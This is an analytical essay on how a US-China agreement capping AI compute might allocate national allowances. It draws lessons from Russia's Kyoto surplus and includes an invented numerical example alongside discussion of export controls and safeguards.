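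Before setting national baselines, negotiators would have to decide whether a chip belongs to the country where it is located, where its owner is based, or where the customer renting it is based. Kyoto mostly avoided this problem by counting emissions where they occurred. Public evidence of where chips are is much weaker than evidence of who owns them. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 3 million chips, or about 15% of the world total, although it looked only for large facilities. Intelligence agencies may know more. A government trying to hide chips would make the count harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with computing power equal to 10,000–100,000 H100s.

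Growth estimates are more consistent, but they measure the compute used for advanced models rather than the number of chips held. Ansari reports that the compute used to train the most advanced systems grew 350 million times in 13 years, and Al Ramiah and colleagues report growth of 1.5 billion times in 14 years. Both figures imply a doubling about every five and a half months. Growiec and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train and run frontier models doubles every six months. The number of chips has probably grown more slowly, because developers can run their chips for longer and devote more of them to one model. None of these estimates shows whether American or Chinese capacity is growing faster.

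If AI compute doubles every six months, a baseline set one year later would be four times as large. For comparison, moving Russia's Kyoto base year from 1990 to 1995 would have cut its assigned amount by about a third.

Records of how much chips are used would be harder to obtain than counts of chips. Cloud companies know from their billing how many chips each customer used and for how long, but these records leave out companies that run their own data centres, and nobody combines them across providers. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers, but Ansari notes that regulators rely on figures the developers report themselves. Electricity use gives only a rough estimate of AI computing, because power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

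Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but Ansari reports that no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy enough of them. Even then, the chips would record only future use, which companies could still inflate.

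## What Russia's case implies for compute allowances based on past use

Allowances based on past use would probably not win over a state that is behind in AI. Russia got its surplus because its emissions had collapsed after the base year. Compute use is growing fast, so a past base year would leave a state short of allowances as it caught up. Other governments could give such a state more than it needs, but a single state could use spare compute to train a dangerous model, a risk that had no equivalent under Kyoto. Easier access to chips might attract China more than spare allowances would. As of late November 2026, however, the United States was tightening its chip controls, and its talks with China covered AI accidents and testing, not limits on compute.

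### An invented example

Suppose an agreement caps the world's AI computing at 100 units a year, the amount the world uses when governments sign it. A leading state uses 70 units, a follower 15 and all other states together 15. The follower expects to need 30 units within three years. In an earlier year, the leader used 16 units, the follower 2 and the others together 2. These numbers are invented.

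| How the agreement sets allowances | Leader | Follower | Others | Total | Follower's shortage after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| Use in the earlier year | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 28 |
| Shares in the earlier year, scaled up to the cap | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Follower's expected need, with a higher cap | 70 | 30 | 15 | 115 | 0 |
| Follower's expected need, with the leader giving up 15 | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 | 0 |

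The second row applies Kyoto's formula with a target of 100%. Every state would have to switch off most of its chips, and the follower would lose 13 of its 15 units. The assumed fivefold growth is modest. Compute would grow 64-fold in three years if it doubled every six months, the estimated rate for frontier models that Growiec and colleagues cite.

Scaling the old shares up to the cap avoids the shutdown but favours the leader even more, because the follower has been catching up. An earlier base year would help a follower that had lost ground. If it had once held 20% of the world's compute, it would get 20 units, which is still 10 too few, so it would need a base year in which it held 30%.

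Raising the cap while keeping the current shares is an inefficient way to help the follower. The cap would have to double to 200 before the follower got 30 units, and the leader would then get 140. It would be more efficient to raise the cap to 115 and give the whole increase to the follower, or to keep the cap at 100 and have other states give up 15 units.

Either of these would give the follower a surplus much like Russia's. If its use grew by about 26% a year, from 15 units to 30, it would use 15 in the first year, 19 in the second and 24 in the third, leaving about 32 of its 90 allowances (36%) unused. Russia left 34% unused in 2008–2012. But Russia still had its surplus at the end of the period, while the follower's would be gone by the fourth year.

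Allowances based on expected need would also rely on the follower's own forecast. Nearly all forecasts of Russia's emissions were too high, even those by people with no reason to exaggerate. Ukraine asked for 60% more allowances for 2013–2020 than it was expected to need.

### Who controls the base year

No government could change Russia's 1990 emissions after the fact, but the United States can affect how many chips China holds in any base year that has not yet passed, because it licenses exports of the most advanced ones. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, American officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 older chips to Chinese buyers, but had allowed the internet company Alibaba only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. If all the approved chips had arrived, and none were already in the estimate of 1.12 million chips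 in China, China's share of the world's chips would have risen from 5.5% to about 9.5%. If both countries expected an agreement to base allowances on chip holdings, the United States would have a reason to refuse such licences, and China would have a reason to buy as many chips as it could.

Export controls could also produce a real Russian-style surplus. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. In the example, a quarter of the follower's use is 3.75 units. If the base year included these units and the leader then cut off the rentals, the follower would have 15 allowances but use only 11.25. Like Russia's, this surplus would come from a loss, but one caused by the leader. The follower could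 use it up as soon as it made or bought enough chips of its own.

The counting rule would determine who gets credit for the same 3.75 units. The agreement would credit them to the countries that host the data centres if it counted chips where they stand, or to the follower if it counted them where the customer has its headquarters.

Buying chips ahead of a base year raises the same problem as the race among Chinese refrigerant makers, except that a large order of chips can change a country's total within months. States could also hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they join an agreement, and inspectors to then search for the rest. Allowances based on holdings would encourage states to declare the chips they have, since a hidden chip earns no allowance, but also to declare chips that are broken, obsolete or not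 yet delivered. A state planning to cheat could still decide that a small hidden stock was worth more than the allowances it would lose.

### One dangerous training run

Surplus emission allowances do harm in proportion to how many are used, and Russia left nearly all of its surplus unused. Surplus compute allowances, however, can do harm even if a state uses very few of them.

One percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips is about 200,000. If each were as fast as an H100 and ran without interruption for a year, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, so one unit would be enough for about six training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level that Miotti and Aguirre would ban. The follower's 15 spare units in the first year would be enough for more than 90. Real training is slower, but even at a third of this speed, one unit would be enough for two runs.

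The follower's ordinary 15 units would also be enough for these runs, so the surplus adds little danger if a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is already dangerous. The surplus matters more if the danger starts at a much higher level, such as 10²⁹ FLOP. In a year, the follower could put at most about 9.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP into a single run with 15 units and about 1.9 × 10²⁹ with 30, so it would need the surplus to reach that level.

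That level would fall over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer would need a twenty-seventh as much after three years, so an allowance that was safe at signing could become dangerous before the follower had used it up.

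A cap on total computing therefore cannot replace a ceiling on each training run. If inspectors could enforce the ceiling, a surplus allowance would let the follower run more AI models for its own users, which is much closer to letting Russia emit more.

Even under a ceiling, the follower could use spare compute for research into better algorithms, but withholding the surplus would do little to stop that. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, listed 36 techniques used to build two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s. He counted only published experiments, so the original researchers probably used more compute than he estimated, though they might have managed with less if they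 had needed to.

### Bargaining power and how long it lasts

Russia could demand concessions because the treaty's 55% rule made its ratification decisive. China would have similar bargaining power over a compute agreement even without such a rule. If the United States stopped AI development alone, a Chinese company would soon catch up. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, according to Scher and colleagues. China's participation would therefore be very valuable to the United States, even if China used far less compute.

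The United States would be just as indispensable. Kyoto could take effect without it, but a compute agreement could not work without the state that has most of the chips. The leader could therefore also demand concessions for joining, and it would resist giving up 15 units to bring in the follower.

The follower's surplus would give it a reason to stay only while the surplus lasted. Russia took no second target once its allowances had no buyers, and in the example the follower would run out of spare units after three years. By then its AI industry would be twice as large, and its leaving would do more damage than staying out would have done at the start. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, so other governments would need to offer the follower something else for most of that time.

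### Chip exports as a counterpart of WTO terms

In its 2004 WTO deal, Russia got easier trade terms that had nothing to do with its allowances. The obvious equivalent for China seems to be access to American chips. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar, encouraging states to join with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions if those fell short. They do not tie these benefits to allowances, and the comparison with Russia's deal is an inference from the Kyoto case.

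#### What the United States allows

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on sales to China of older processors such as Nvidia's H200. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), officials would review each application, an independent US laboratory would test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States.

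This last condition already works as a fairly generous quota. In the invented example, the follower has about a fifth as much compute as the leader. If it could buy half as much as the leader each year, it would reach 30 units by the time the leader reached 100. But the condition only set a maximum for older chips, and deliveries stayed far below the number approved.

Beijing was one reason for that. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese government was letting H200s in only case by case, and that most of the chips each company had permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing encouraged companies to use Chinese processors. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company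 was no longer shipping these chips to China, but Nvidia did not explain why.

The United States tightened its controls on overseas data centres with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a cloud company cannot avoid it by spreading a customer across several sites. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 18 January 2027.

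The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running continuously for four months, that many chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the training limit Scher and colleagues propose and just below the one Al Ramiah and colleagues use as an example. The rule also assigns rented computing to the country where the customer or its parent company is headquartered. If data centres check their customers' ownership as the rule requires, they will collect some of the records that national allowances would need.

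#### What the two governments are discussing

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The talks would cover the risks and benefits of AI, according to China's account as summarised in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

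The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On his return, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent mentioned one point of agreement, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

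None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute or an offer of chips in return for one. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

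The chip dispute is unresolved. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* and a separate report from the summit, both in The Straits Times. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

#### Would China accept chips as payment?

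China restricts imports of the older chips that the United States is willing to sell, so permission to buy more of them may be worth little to China. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none. Chinese developers do want the newest chips. Citing the White House, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times, in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. A promise of no further controls might also be valuable to China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that stopping the spiral of new controls was very important for China.

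Compensating the follower with chips would increase its compute, which conflicts with the aim of limiting it. Compensation through trade terms mostly avoids this problem, although the EU's concession on gas prices had a small flaw of the same kind, since cheap gas gave Russian industry less reason to save energy. The conflict would be much more direct with chips. The United States could reduce it by delivering chips only to monitored data centres, or by offering access to computing there instead of chips.

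The Russian deal also suggests that China would worry about whether the benefit would last. The EU's agreement with Russia became part of the terms on which Russia joined the WTO, whereas the United States relaxed its chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November. China would have to give less weight to any promise that the administration making it, or the next one, could withdraw. But a benefit that can be withdrawn also gives a state a reason to keep its side of the deal, and the EU lost this leverage once Russia joined the WTO.

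Tariff cuts may be a better equivalent because they add no compute. The United States and China have already agreed on a $30 billion framework for them. One department could also negotiate on tariffs and AI together. Bessent's Treasury is involved in the AI talks, and according to The Vanguard USA, the agency that issued the November rule said it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. In 2004 the European Commission likewise handled Russia's WTO terms while pressing it to ratify Kyoto. Linking the two subjects would also let China make demands, for example by restricting its exports of critical minerals.

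### Giving a reluctant state more than it needs

None of the main compute proposals appears to discuss deliberately offering a reluctant state a surplus, so the arguments for and against it are inferences from Kyoto and the example above.

A surplus could let a state give up little by joining, as it did for Russia, where a modest trade concession was then probably enough to secure ratification. A follower in AI has a stronger reason to fear a limit, since allowances based on current use would keep it permanently behind. With allowances of 30 units, it could double its use before the agreement limited it. The surplus might also do little harm to other states. Russia hardly used its spare allowances, and in the example the follower would need several years to buy or build enough chips to use all of its own.

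Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan add some support for the idea that surplus allowances can affect whether a country joins an agreement. All three stayed out of Kyoto's second commitment period after the other governments cancelled the surplus the three had asked for.

But Russia's surplus did not lead it to ratify quickly, and Australia stayed out for ten years despite a generous limit. A surplus may remove an objection to joining without giving a government a reason to join soon. Reluctant states are also hard to tell from bluffing ones. Russia may have intended to ratify anyway, and if reluctance earns extra allowances, more states will act reluctant. The other states in the example, which together account for 15 units, could reasonably ask for the same treatment as the follower, much as Batruch expected developing countries to cite Russia's surplus as a precedent.

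Raising the cap to supply the extra units also allows 15% more computing worldwide than at signing, in an agreement meant to slow AI down. If the cap stays fixed, the leader must switch off more than a fifth of its compute to give the follower room it does not yet need.

The strongest objection to offering a reluctant state surplus compute allowances is the risk of a dangerous training run. If nobody can enforce a ceiling on each run, the surplus gives that state more compute when other governments have least reason to trust it. With an enforced ceiling and a short time limit, a modest surplus seems defensible, though direct payments or trade terms would secure the same cooperation with less risk.

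### Safeguards on a surplus

Kyoto put few restrictions on surplus allowances. A compute agreement could be much stricter.

| Safeguard | What Kyoto did | What would happen in the example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Later limits needed each state's consent | The follower keeps 30 units even after better algorithms make them dangerous |
| No carry-over | States could save all unused allowances, until the Doha rules restricted their use | The follower saves 32 units and uses 62 in the fourth year, more than a leader cut to 55 |
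| Limits on transfer | A minimum reserve that left Russia free to sell its whole surplus | The leader buys 15 units and runs 85 under the higher cap |
| Ceiling on each training run | No equivalent | The follower spends a whole year's allowance on one model |

Surplus allowances should expire after two or three years unless both sides renew them. Scher and colleagues would let a small executive council, at first only the United States and China, change the agreement as AI develops. If China held the surplus, it could block any cut. With automatic expiry, the state that wants to keep the surplus would have to persuade the other to renew it.

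Carry-over is easier to rule out for compute than it was under Kyoto. Barnett describes a cap on the operations a developer or researcher may use, with a budget that resets at regular intervals. His example is 10²¹ FLOP a month, which one H100 would use up in about 12 days. A state's allowance could work the same way. Later allowances must not then depend on how much of the current one a state uses, or the follower will run its chips for no purpose to protect its share.

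**Transfer** rules need to limit renting as well as selling. Without a rule on who the customer can be, the follower could host foreign companies' training in its own data centres and in effect sell them its allowance. If the cap stayed at 100 and the follower sold its 15 spare units back to the leader, the leader would be paying to keep the 70 it already had. Paying the follower directly would have the same effect without a market.

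Hardware could enforce some of these rules. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small security circuits on a chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Once the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but the design has no working prototype yet. Current chips have counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined state because software can reach them.

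Inspectors would have to do this in the meantime. Koopmanschap and Barten describe facilities where inspectors keep chips switched off and check continuously that they stay off. The follower's spare units could be chips held in such facilities, or the leader could deliver chips only as the follower's permitted use grew. Either method would work only for chips that inspectors knew about, and late delivery would not restrain a follower that made its own chips.

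All these safeguards make the surplus less valuable to the follower. If it could neither sell nor save its spare units, their only benefit would be the assurance that the limit would not constrain it for a few years. Russia's experience suggests that this assurance still has some value, since Russia apparently sold no allowances directly and benefited mainly from a limit that required no cuts. The safeguards should be in the agreement from the start, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan refused their new targets when other governments later restricted the surplus.
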